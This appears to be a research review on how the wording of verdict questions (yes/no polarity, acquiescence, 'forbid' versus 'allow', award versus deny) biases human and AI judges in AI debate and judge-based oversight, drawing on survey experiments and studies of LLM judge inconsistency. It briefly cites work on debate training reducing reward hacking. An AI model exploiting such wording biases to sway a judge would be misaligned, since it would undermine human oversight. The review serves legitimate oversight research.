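# How question wording biases verdicts in AI debate and judge-based oversight

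## What a judge is asked in AI debate

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their human supervisors to check directly. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which model has won. When developers use debate to train the models, this verdict also determines which behaviour is rewarded.

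After hearing the arguments, the judge reaches that verdict by answering a question, called the verdict question here. In a dispute over whether a piece of software is safe, the question could be "Is it safe?" or "Is it unsafe?" The decision is the same, with yes and no swapped, so a judge who weighed only the evidence would answer yes to one and no to the other. Survey respondents often answer such pairs inconsistently, because some of them tend to agree with whatever claim a question contains, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. If debate judges have this habit or a similar one, the wording of the verdict question can give one debater an advantage that doesn't come from the evidence.

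### Why a weak judge needs a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train models on tasks that are too hard for people to judge directly. People can teach a model some tasks by demonstration, such as labelling images. There are other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, that people cannot perform but can recognise when done well. For harder tasks, people can do neither, because the work is too complicated to follow or contains a flaw too subtle to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be wrong, in which case someone has to point out that error, and so on. In a debate, the models continue until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to settle.

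In the original game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then reads everything and decides which agent wins. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, which lowers the other's. Developers would train the agents by self-play, setting a model against a copy of itself, much as earlier systems learned Go.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last unanswered point, not compare the two places in full. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as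 an empirical claim whose truth could vary with the question and the judge.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) formalizes how the verdict becomes a reward. A verifier V reads the problem x and the two players' contributions, a and b, and outputs 1 or 0. The first player's expected payoff is the probability that V(x, a, b) = 1, and the second player's is one minus that probability. So anything that makes a 1 more likely raises the first player's expected payoff and lowers the second's, whether or not it is related to the truth about x.

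*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes training a model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems with a reward of this kind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements supply the reward.) One copy of the model, called Alice, writes a solution, and another, called Bob, criticises it. A weaker judge model then votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. A change in the judge's instructions that flipped one vote would therefore shift each player's reward by 0.125.

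### Debate, consultancy and proposer-critic debate

In most experiments on *debate*, researchers assign the two answers in advance, one right and one wrong. The debaters argue for several rounds, often writing at the same time so that neither can respond to the other within a round. The judge reads the transcript and picks one of the two answers. Some researchers also record the judge's confidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges picked one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

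In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then accepts or rejects that answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a baseline to find out what the second debater contributes. In their version, the researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half of the time, and the judge sees both candidate answers, so rejecting the adviser's answer means choosing the other. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested an open form in which the adviser chooses what to argue for. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

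In *proposer-critic debate*, the judge evaluates a single answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a version in which a proposer writes a solution to a programming or logic problem and defends it. A critic is free to agree or disagree, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. If the solution is good, the critic can agree with it and both can be right. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, Bob's reward rises with every vote against Alice, even though one of the prompts told him to confirm correct solutions.

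Unlike two-answer debate, this format is asymmetric. Only the proposer's answer is judged, so "correct" always means that the proposer was right. Recent theory also tends toward this format. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the two systems as arguing over whether one AI output is correct, whereas the agents in the 2018 version each began by stating their own answer.

### The forms a verdict question takes

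The formats leave open what exactly the judge has to answer, and researchers have filled the gap in at least four ways.

Some experiments have the judge choose between two named answers. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Their human judges had "to determine the correct answer", and did so by dividing probability between the two candidates, such as 70% and 30%. A logarithmic scoring rule gave the judges an incentive to report their true beliefs. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) took questions from the same collection and told its AI judges to "choose the answer you think is most likely to be correct" and to reply with the letter A or B.

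When a judge chooses between two named answers, neither is a "yes", which removes one source of bias but leaves others. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges favoured certain answer positions, so they ran every debate a second time with the order swapped. Judges may also respond to how each answer is phrased. One pair of statements in the study by Carro and colleagues describes American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s either as constraining an existing market or as exploratory research. These statements differ in much more than which is true, so if judges prefer one, it is hard to tell what they are responding to.

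In a second form, the judge decides whether one proposed answer is correct or incorrect, as in the proposer-critic debates of Elasky and colleagues. In a similar form, the judge decides whether a claim is true or false. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) held debates about COVID-19 and had the judge finish with the word "Verdict" followed by True or False.

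Judges may also be asked which debater did better. Irving and colleagues suggested the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", and the judge in the DeepMind experiment ends by writing either Alice or Bob. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, describes an unusual variant in which the judge decides whether a claim together with an objection is "more accurate and helpful than the claim on its own". The group worried about asymmetries between debaters, and wrote rules under which both sides build a case and both attack. The closing question is still asymmetric, because a yes always favours the debater who raised the objection.

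In practice, a single prompt can mix different forms of question. Khan and colleagues told the judge in a consultancy to "determine if the consultant is correct", a yes-or-no question, but then asked for an answer of A or B. Rahman and colleagues asked their AI judge to determine "which debater presents the more convincing case", but required an answer of True or False. A judge could easily find one debater more convincing and still think that debater's claim false, and the prompt includes no instruction about which judgment should determine the verdict.

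Kenton, Janzer and colleagues combined the forms in the opposite way. Their judge names a winner, but is supposed to decide by whether Alice's final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. In one transcript, the judge reasons that a single incorrect step makes the whole solution incorrect and names Bob the winner, applying a stricter test than the researchers intended.

### One patch, several questions

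A single example will serve from here on. A model has written a patch for a company's login software. Call the patch *safe* if it introduces no exploitable security flaw and *unsafe* if it introduces at least one, so that exactly one of the two words applies. One debater, the defender, argues that the patch is safe. The other, the objector, argues that it is unsafe. The judge may get any of these questions:

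| Verdict question | The defender wins on | The objector wins on |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | yes | no |
| Is it unsafe? | no | yes |
| Is it safe or unsafe? | safe | unsafe |
| Is the answer "It is safe" correct or incorrect? | correct | incorrect |
| True or false: the patch is safe. | true | false |
| Which debater is right about the patch? | the defender | the objector |

Given the definitions, all six come to the same decision. What varies is the word each debater needs from the judge.

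The *polarity* of a yes-or-no question is which of two opposite answers counts as "yes". The defender argues for "yes" if the question is "Is it safe?", and the objector does if it is "Is it unsafe?" Polarity has been part of the theory of debate from the beginning. When Irving and colleagues compare debate with problems in computational complexity, Alice tries to make the human "say yes" and Bob tries to make the human "say no". Which debater argues for "yes" does not bias the result in their mathematics, where an algorithm stands in for the human and outputs a bit. Whether it affects the verdict of a person or a language model is an open question.

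Two versions of a question form a *flip pair* if they pose the same decision and differ in one feature. "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?" are a flip pair for polarity. Without further definitions, "Is it safe?" and "Is it dangerous?" are not a flip pair, because a patch that isn't safe might still not be what most people would call dangerous.

A *wording effect* is a change in the verdict caused by phrasing alone, while the arguments and the meaning of the question stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 judges read a transcript and answer "Is it safe?", and 60 say yes. Another 100 comparable judges read the same transcript and answer "Is it unsafe?", and 50 say yes. The defender wins 60 times under the first wording and 50 times under the second, so the wording effect is ten percentage points, ignoring chance differences between the groups. The two shares of yes answers add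 up to 110%, whereas without a wording effect they would add up to 100%, however strong the arguments were.

Unlike that calculation, measuring *side advantage* requires knowing whether the patch is really safe. Side advantage is the difference between the two sides' win rates, each measured over the debates in which that side is correct. If the defender wins 80% of debates about safe patches and the objector wins 70% of debates about unsafe patches, the defender has a side advantage of ten percentage points. Wording is only one possible cause, so a side advantage is evidence about wording only if it changes when the wording does. Khan and colleagues observe that some answers are easier to defend than others, and an objector who can show the judge one working exploit may have an easier task than a defender who has to argue that none exists.

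### Wording and the standard of proof

A judge can consistently give different answers to two similar questions when the wording changes what is being asked. A judge who thinks the patch is 80% likely to be safe should say yes to "Is it more likely safe than not?" If "proven" requires a probability of 95%, the same judge should say no to "Is it proven safe?"

The same arithmetic shows that "Is it proven safe?" and "Is it proven unsafe?" are not a flip pair. At 80%, the judge should say no to both, since neither claim has reached 95%. The flip of "Is it proven safe?" is the clumsier "Does its safety remain unproven?", to which this judge should say yes.

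A company may have good reason to require proof that a patch to its login system is safe before installing it, if a bad patch would do far more harm than a delay. This requirement is a decision about how to act under uncertainty, and it deliberately favours the objector in close cases.

Judge prompts sometimes set a standard of this sort. The main version of Elasky and colleagues' prompt for programming tasks required a concrete failing input before the judge could mark the proposer wrong. Another clause, which they summarise as "lean toward correct when in doubt", also put the burden of proof on whoever disputes the answer. The researchers later repeated the judging without these two clauses and without two others that worked against the proposer, which told the judge to work through an example independently and to treat the proposer's defence as biased.

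Removing the four clauses raised the smaller of two judge models' macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774, but barely changed it in debate. Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and on incorrect answers, where 1 is perfect. A judge from another model family did worse without the clauses, partly because more of its replies were malformed. Because the experiment removed all four clauses at once, it doesn't show how much the burden of proof contributed.

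The harder cases are those where nobody states a standard of proof. An engineer might answer yes to "Is it safe?" only with solid assurance, and yes to "Is it unsafe?" only if there is a known flaw. If the engineer is 80% confident that it is safe, the answer to both questions is no. This looks like a bias towards "no", but it may only reflect the different standards the engineer reasonably applies to "safe" and "unsafe".

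To tell the two apart, the question has to state how likely the claim must be for the judge to answer yes, and use the same wording for both polarities. For example, it could say "Answer yes if you think it more likely than not that the patch is safe", and then the same sentence with "unsafe". The prompt from Khan and colleagues does this for named answers with the phrase "most likely to be correct". Michael and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting probabilities, so whoever uses the verdict can set the threshold.

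## How question wording changes people's answers

Most of what researchers know about reworded questions comes from opinion surveys, and much of it from split-sample experiments. In these experiments, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, give each group a different wording and compare the answers. Random assignment means the groups should hold much the same opinions, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the wording. The earlier patch example uses the same design with two groups of judges.

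Respondents lean towards yes under both wordings of some questions and towards no under both wordings of others. In a debate, either lean helps the debater who needs that answer.

### How large acquiescence is

Acquiescence occurs even when people have nothing to agree with. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) reviews experiments in which people heard no question and had to guess which answers the experimenter was imagining. They guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". Other researchers asked people whether they agreed with pairs of opposite statements, such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing". If people answered consistently, the two answers would have a strong negative correlation, but the average correlation across more than 40 studies was only −0.22.

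Krosnick estimates that people's tendency to agree with a statement, whatever it says, has an average effect of about ten percentage points. In ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. In another eight, 14% more people agreed with a statement than picked the same view when they had to choose between two views.

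If everyone either agrees or disagrees, the gap between 52% and 42% measures the same thing as the gap between 22% and 10%. Someone who agrees with a statement and disagrees with its opposite adds equally to the 52% and the 42%, so they don't change the first gap. That gap is therefore the share of people who agree with both statements minus the share who disagree with both, which is also how the wording effect is defined for the patch.

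The ten points are the gap between two wordings, so they don't measure the share of people who agree with everything or how much one statement overstates support for a view. If the two wordings push answers equally far in opposite directions, each accounts for about five points. Comparing a single statement with a forced choice isolates the statement's effect, assuming the forced choice is neutral, and that gap is 14 points. The studies used different questions, so the figures need not match, but the spread is a reason to read "about ten" as a rough order of magnitude.

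Schuman and Presser (1981), still a standard reference, used split-sample experiments to compare three forms of a question. One group agrees or disagrees with a statement, another does the same with its reverse, and a third chooses between the two views. For the patch, the questions would be "Do you agree or disagree that the patch is safe?", "Do you agree or disagree that the patch is unsafe?" and "Is the patch safe or unsafe?" If the first two groups' answers conflict, comparing each with the third group's can suggest which wording shifted answers more.

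Krosnick reports comparable acquiescence for true/false and yes/no questions, including questions with a correct answer. People answer such questions correctly more often when the correct answer is "yes" or "true". When they admit to guessing on a true/false question, they say "true" more often than "false". A judge who has to guess about the patch might do the same.

The habit of agreeing is only partly a fixed trait. People who often agree with one set of agree/disagree items tend to agree with an unrelated set too, but only moderately (an average correlation of 0.34). For yes/no questions the correlation is only 0.16, which suggests that the habit may be weaker with that format. Since neither correlation is high, developers could not expect to solve the problem by screening out a few judges who say yes to everything.

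### Why people agree

Sociologists have explained acquiescence as deference. Respondents may see the interviewer or researcher as having higher status, assume the statement is the researcher's view, and go along with it out of respect. If so, people of lower status should acquiesce more. Some studies found this, but Krosnick counts just as many that did not. Psychologists have more often pointed to an agreeable personality. People who acquiesce do tend to be more sociable and cooperative, though these relationships are not especially strong.

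Krosnick favours an explanation based on effort. To answer a question carefully, respondents must work out what it asks, search their memory for relevant information, combine what they find and choose a response. Those who are tired, unmotivated or find the question too hard may settle for an answer that is good enough, which Krosnick calls satisficing. At the extreme, they agree without considering the statement, because agreeing is polite and easy.

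In a milder form of satisficing, people search their memory but stop early. Given a statement, most people first look for reasons why it is true. If they tire before they reach the reasons why it is false, they agree. A judge might treat a transcript the same way, first recalling the objector's best points when asked "Is it unsafe?" and the defender's when asked "Is it safe?" The judge could then reach different verdicts while answering sincerely both times.

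The evidence fits the effort explanation best. Acquiescence is more common when questions are difficult, when people are tired, when researchers have encouraged them to guess, and among people with more limited cognitive skills. It is also more common over the telephone than face to face, presumably because people feel less accountable. However, people who are less confident in their opinions, or care less about the topic, do not acquiesce more, as we would expect if they were saving effort. The judges who are least sure of their verdicts may therefore not be the ones most affected by the wording.

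### "Forbid" and "allow"

In the best-known wording experiment, Rugg (1941) asked one group of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group whether it should forbid them. 62% said no to allowing the speeches, but only 46% said yes to forbidding them. *Forbid Or Allow?* (Frankovic) gives the figures as 75% and 54%, probably because they leave out people with no opinion. Either way, many people who would not "allow" the speeches would not "forbid" them either.

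This is the reverse of acquiescence, since people said no too often to both questions. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the experiment as part of a project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, and found a larger effect than Rugg had. The samples covered ten countries and seven languages, but they were convenience samples and did not represent national populations (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022, *Lack of replication or generalization?*).

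The effect of choosing "forbid" or "not allow" varies a great deal with the topic. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a large American survey, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. The same survey found almost no difference for a speech by an admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, describe a meta-analysis by Holleman that found a large average effect, but with so much variation that some new experiments should be expected to show the opposite effect.

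One explanation is that "forbid" is a stronger word than "not allow". Forbidding a speech sounds like suppressing it, while allowing it may suggest approval, so people without a strong view reject both proposals and produce the asymmetry. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, found support for this account in four experiments with 1,008 German adults. Holleman's later work, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, attributes the asymmetry to how respondents translate their attitudes into "yes" and "no", which differs between the two questions even though the attitudes are similar.

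On either account, the respondents may be applying a different standard to each question, like the engineer who answers no to both "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?", so they are not necessarily making a mistake.

Kamoen and colleagues compared twelve experiments in which Dutch readers rated a text on thirteen pairs of opposite adjectives. Some readers rated how far they agreed with the positive word, others rated how far they agreed with the negative word, and others placed the text on a scale between the two. For five of the pairs, people disagreed with the negative word more than they agreed with the positive one. For example, readers rated the text 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of roughly seven points, when asked whether it was "impersonal" than when asked whether it was "personal". The other eight pairs, including "clear" and "unclear" and "interesting" and "uninteresting", showed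 no consistent effect across the experiments.

"Unsafe" is formed the same way as "unclear", but calling a colleague's patch unsafe is a more serious charge than calling a leaflet unclear. Asking "Is it unsafe?" will hurt the objector if judges are reluctant to make that charge, but help the objector if judges tend to say yes to whatever they are asked. These tendencies could cancel out, so a judge who shows no overall wording effect may still have both.

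A word can change people's answers because of what it stands for. Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether someone who wanted to make a speech against religion should "be allowed to speak" or, in another version of the question, "be allowed the freedom to speak". Support rose from 65.8% to 71.7% when the question mentioned freedom. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment on probability samples totaling 23,370 respondents in the United States and ten other countries. They found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. They attribute the pattern to how much each national culture prizes freedom. Whatever the reason, the same wording may bias some populations of judges and not others.

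### True or false

Whether a government should forbid a speech is a matter of opinion, but a debate judge usually has to decide a matter of fact. The closest parallel to that task is Hill and Roberts's (2023) work on political misinformation. Researchers often measure belief in false claims by asking people whether a claim is true. Of the 28 such studies that Hill and Roberts examined, 27 used agree/disagree, true/false or yes/no answers. If people tend to say "true", these studies will overstate how many believe the claim.

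To measure how much wording changes people's answers, Hill and Roberts put 53 questions to people in the United States and China over six surveys. They wrote a second version of each question with the opposite meaning, mostly by adding or removing "not". For example, one version stated that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and the other that he had not. They showed each person one of the two versions at random. They then compared the share of people who called the original claim true with the share who called its negation false, counting "don't know" as not accepting the original claim in both cases.

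On all but one of the 53 questions, more people accepted the claim when that meant agreeing with a statement than when it meant disagreeing with the opposite statement. The size of the gap varied widely. In one survey, 64% agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails from Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016, but 22% disagreed with the statement that he had not. On the rumour that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, the gap among Chinese respondents was 43 points. The exception was a claim that the American government had planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, for which the gap was 12.5 points in the other direction.

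Some of the reworded claims may not have been exact opposites, so Hill and Roberts repeated the analysis with 35 questions whose two versions were plainly equivalent, and the pattern remained. Neither paying people for correct answers nor asking for a probability instead of a true-or-false answer removed it. The probability result matters for debates because collecting probabilities is an obvious way to avoid a forced yes or no. A judge stating the probability that the patch is safe is still considering only one claim. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study divided probability between two named answers, which at least showed them both.

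Hill and Roberts also offer a correction. Suppose that agreement adds the same amount, δ, to acceptance of a claim under the original wording as it takes away under the reversed wording. If Y* is the share who really accept the claim, the two surveys measure

Y(original) = Y* + δ and Y(reversed) = Y* − δ.

The average of the two results is then Y*, and half their difference is δ. For the FBI question, this gives 43% real acceptance and a bias of 21 points. The correction depends on the push being equally strong in both directions, which Hill and Roberts did not test. It also corrects only the group average, not any one person's answer.

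The bias was also greater among people with less education or weaker numerical skills, among those at either political extreme, and for claims that suited the respondent's politics. A judge who already expects the company's engineers to write good patches might therefore acquiesce more to "Is it safe?" than to "Is it unsafe?", in which case averaging the answers to the two questions would not fully remove the bias.

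### Awarding and denying custody

People can also give inconsistent answers when neither option is a "yes". Shafir (1993) asked some participants which of two divorced parents they would award custody of a child, and others which parent they would deny custody. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had striking advantages and drawbacks, such as a very close relationship with the child but a lot of travel for work.

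With only two parents, denying custody to one means awarding it to the other, so the share of people awarding custody to Parent B and the share denying it should add up to 100%. But they were 64% and 55%, for a total of 119%. Parent B had more strengths and more weaknesses than the other parent. Shafir's explanation was that people give more weight to strengths when they are looking for reasons to choose, and to weaknesses when they are looking for reasons to reject.

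Large replications with the original materials mostly failed. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, gave the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries and found a small effect in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this result as a failure. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 participants. Two problems gave results like the originals, two gave opposite results, and four, including the custody problem, showed no effect.

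Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that people now see the original descriptions of the parents differently. When asked to rate the descriptions, people saw several traits that used to seem neutral, such as "average working hours", as clearly good, so Parent A was no longer the bland option. Shafir and Cheek wrote new descriptions to restore the contrast, and the effect returned in two preregistered experiments with more than 500 participants each.

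| Custody experiment | Awarded to Parent B | Denied to Parent B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir (1993) | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, original descriptions | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% |
| Shafir and Cheek, first new version | 71% | 57% | 128% |

The effect has survived, but only for carefully matched materials. Shafir co-wrote the work that revived it, which is a reason to want an independent replication, though changed attitudes to work and family plausibly explain the earlier failures. Researchers agree less about the mechanism. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, defends a rival account, first proposed by Wedell in 1997, that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection and therefore give more weight to the differences between the options when choosing. Choosing would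 then exaggerate the striking option's overall advantage or disadvantage. Shafir and Cheek accept that this may contribute, along with plain mistakes in answering.

For the patch, the equivalent pair would be "Should the company install it?" and "Should the company reject it?" An ambitious patch that fixes a serious problem but changes a lot of sensitive code resembles Parent B, and could do well under the first question and badly under the second. The wording would have less effect on a patch with little to be said for or against it. But half of Shafir's problems showed no effect when repeated, so the effect can't be assumed for a particular pair of questions without testing.

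### Balanced questions

Survey designers who measure an attitude with many items can limit these effects by wording half the items so that agreement shows the attitude and half so that disagreement does. Someone who agrees with everything then lands in the middle of the scale. This prevents some false conclusions. Hill and Roberts recount how earlier researchers had found less educated Americans to be more authoritarian, using a scale on which every "agree" counted as authoritarian. *The American Voter* (1960) showed that the difference came entirely from less educated people's greater tendency to agree. But a balanced scale doesn't reveal what someone who agrees with everything thinks, because their middle score comes from answers that cancel out and not from a moderate opinion.

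A single question can name both alternatives, as in "Is it safe or unsafe?" Krosnick's forced-choice comparison suggests that this can change answers substantially. But Kamoen and colleagues quote Schuman and Presser's conclusion that adding "or oppose" to a question makes little difference if the question already implies that people may be opposed. These findings are compatible because adding "or not" to "Is the patch safe?" gives judges no new information, whereas a choice between two stated views gives them a second view to consider. In the Dutch experiments, too, scales that named both adjectives produced much the same ratings as questions with only the positive adjective. Naming both alternatives therefore does not reliably produce an answer halfway between the answers to the two one-sided questions.

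Designers can also replace agreement with an item-specific scale, whose answers describe the thing being rated. Instead of agreeing or disagreeing that "my health is excellent", people rate their health from poor to excellent. Saris and colleagues (2010) argued for such scales. An agree/disagree item requires respondents to judge their health and then translate that judgement into a level of agreement, which adds effort and room for error. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, has adopted item-specific scales. A judge could similarly rate the patch from "certainly unsafe" to "certainly safe". This scale contains no claim to agree with, but one end still has to come first.

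Reversed items such as "The patch is not safe" cause problems of their own. To reject the statement, a judge has to deny a negative, and someone reading quickly may miss the "not". The resulting errors can look just like acquiescence. Suppose 80% of judges believe the patch is safe, and one judge in ten misses the "not" but is otherwise consistent. The share who appear to think the patch is safe will be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, six points lower than under the positive wording. If only 20% believe the patch is safe, the same mistake raises the apparent share to 26%. Misreading pulls the result towards 50%, so the direction of the gap depends on the majority opinion, whereas acquiescence always favours the claim in the question. An experimenter who tests only patches that most judges consider safe could not tell misreading from acquiescence.

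Using an opposite word instead of "not" causes the same problem as "forbid". "Dangerous" is easier to read than "not safe", but it makes a stronger claim. A designer has to choose between an exact negation that people sometimes misread and a natural antonym that may not be an exact opposite. "Unsafe" is a fair compromise if the question defines it, as the patch example does.

### From respondents to judges

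Survey respondents answer from memory, and if they stop searching after finding a few reasons to agree, no one reminds them of reasons to disagree. In AI debate, the side arguing against the claim supplies those reasons. If one-sided memory search causes much of this acquiescence, a good debate should reduce it. However, the judge still has to recall and weigh the arguments after reading a long transcript, and may start with those that support the claim in the question.

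Survey respondents also lose nothing by answering carelessly, while a debate judge may have a professional duty to be accurate or pay that depends on accuracy. Acquiescence is less common in face-to-face interviews, which suggests that accountability helps. But the bias persisted when Hill and Roberts paid for correct answers, which suggests that money alone does not eliminate it, at least when people don't know the facts and can't find them out.

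Difficulty may have the opposite effect, because people acquiesce more when a question is hard, and developers turn to debate for hard questions. A transcript full of technical claims about login software could give a judge more information than a survey respondent has, but the judge may be no better able to use it. Fatigue may also affect the two differently, since most respondents answer many short questions in a row, while a judge answers one after a long read. When the judge is a language model, it is uncertain whether the explanations for human answers apply, since they rely on politeness, tiredness and how people search their memories.

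## How AI judges respond when a question is reworded

Survey researchers usually ask different groups "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?", because someone who has just answered one question will remember that answer when asked the other. A language model can answer each question in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other, so researchers can check each item for contradictions instead of only comparing totals.

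Some models lean towards yes and others towards no, and one model's lean can change with the subject or the language, so these experiments have not found a single habit comparable to human acquiescence. The judges in them assess an answer, a text or a claim without hearing two sides argue about it, and a debate could make them more or less sensitive to how the question is worded.

### The same item asked both ways

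In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI judges four tasks. The judges decided whether an answer was truthful, whether a text was toxic, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a response gave concrete help towards a prohibited goal. The last task had 300 items and the others 1,000 each. Every judge answered a positive and a negative question about each item, such as whether the answer was "truthful" and whether it was "not truthful". The judges wrote one sentence of reasoning before each yes or no.

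If p₁₁ is the share of items that get two yeses and p₀₀ the share that get two noes, the two main measures are

inconsistency = p₁₁ + p₀₀ and acquiescence = (p₁₁ − p₀₀) / 2.

Hwang and colleagues define acquiescence as the share of yes answers across both wordings, minus 50%. The wording effect, as defined for the patch, is p₁₁ − p₀₀, which is twice their figure.

| Judge | Inconsistency on truthfulness | Average inconsistency, four tasks | Acquiescence (points) |
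|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 66.3% | +0.2 |

The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. A judge that answered by coin toss would contradict itself on half of the items. The two models at the bottom contradicted themselves more often, so they must often have given the same answer regardless of the question. Qwen 2.5 3B mostly repeated "no". The smallest Llama gave two yeses about as often as two noes, so its acquiescence is close to zero even though it was the least consistent judge.

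All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the six Qwen models split evenly. The leans were small among the larger models. Doubling the leans gives a wording effect of about +5 points for Llama 3.3 70B and −3 for GPT-5, compared with roughly +10 in the human surveys that Krosnick reviewed. GPT-5's results imply that it said no to both questions for nearly 4% of the items and yes to both for about 1%.

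A judge that is consistent on average can still be very inconsistent on particular tasks. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4% of the grammar items but on 71% of the toxicity items. Across all the judges, inconsistency was highest for prohibited help and truthfulness, which is the task closest to a debate verdict.

Chance explains few of the changes in verdict that follow a rewording, at least for GPT-5-mini. When Hwang and colleagues ran it three times with identical prompts, its decisions differed on 0.8% of items, compared with 5.7% when the wording changed. Chance matters more when the decision is close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of good answers, judging each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, though some of that may be because the order of the answers varied between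 runs. An evenly matched debate may be just as hard to judge, so a single change of verdict after a rewording would be weak evidence that the wording was responsible.

GPT-5's explanations give some idea of how the contradictions arise. When asked whether a response gave concrete guidance for stealing from a charity, GPT-5 answered no because the response was vague. When asked whether the same response avoided giving such guidance, it also answered no, because the response suggested setting up a fake charity, which was a specific tactic. Hwang and colleagues see this as rationalisation after the fact. But the prompt doesn't specify how concrete the guidance has to be, so GPT-5 may have applied a demanding standard to whichever claim it was asked about.

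### Agreeing, disagreeing and answering "no"

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree and concluded that in English they tend to answer "no" instead. GPT-4o, two Llama models, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 2 27B classified legal texts with one-word answers in nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish.

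Each question came in five forms. In one task, the neutral form asked what type of sentence the text was, with "Definition" and "Other" as the possible answers. The other four forms were "Is the sentence defining a term?", "Do you agree that the sentence is defining a term?", and two versions of the latter that began with "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree".

In English, all five models moved towards the second option when the neutral question became a plain yes-or-no question. GPT-4o chose the second option for 1,265 of 3,394 items in the neutral form, but for 2,145 in the yes-or-no form, where choosing it meant answering "no". Braun attributes the shift to the word "no" itself rather than to a tendency to disagree, which should have produced more yeses when the question was "Do you disagree?" Four of the five models still answered "no" to that question more often than they had chosen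 the second option in the neutral form, although "no" now meant accepting the first option.

That conclusion depends on the baseline. In the neutral form, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" also means choosing the first option, but GPT-4o did so only 1,476 times, so by this comparison it answered "no" too rarely rather than too often. It chose the first option less often under both the "agree" and the "disagree" questions, which would happen if the neutral form had biased it toward that option.

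In at least one task, the neutral form of the question biased the model toward one answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Cap" for all but five of 1,246 contract clauses, though only half of the clauses capped liability. With the yes-or-no question, its accuracy rose from 50% to 80%, so most of the additional "no" answers were correct.

Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions directly avoids the neutral form. Adding the two shares of yes answers and subtracting 100% gives the wording effect, which can be compared with Hwang and colleagues' results for the three models in both studies.

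| Model | Wording effect in Hwang and colleagues | Wording effect in Braun, English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4 points | +26 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5 points | +30 points |
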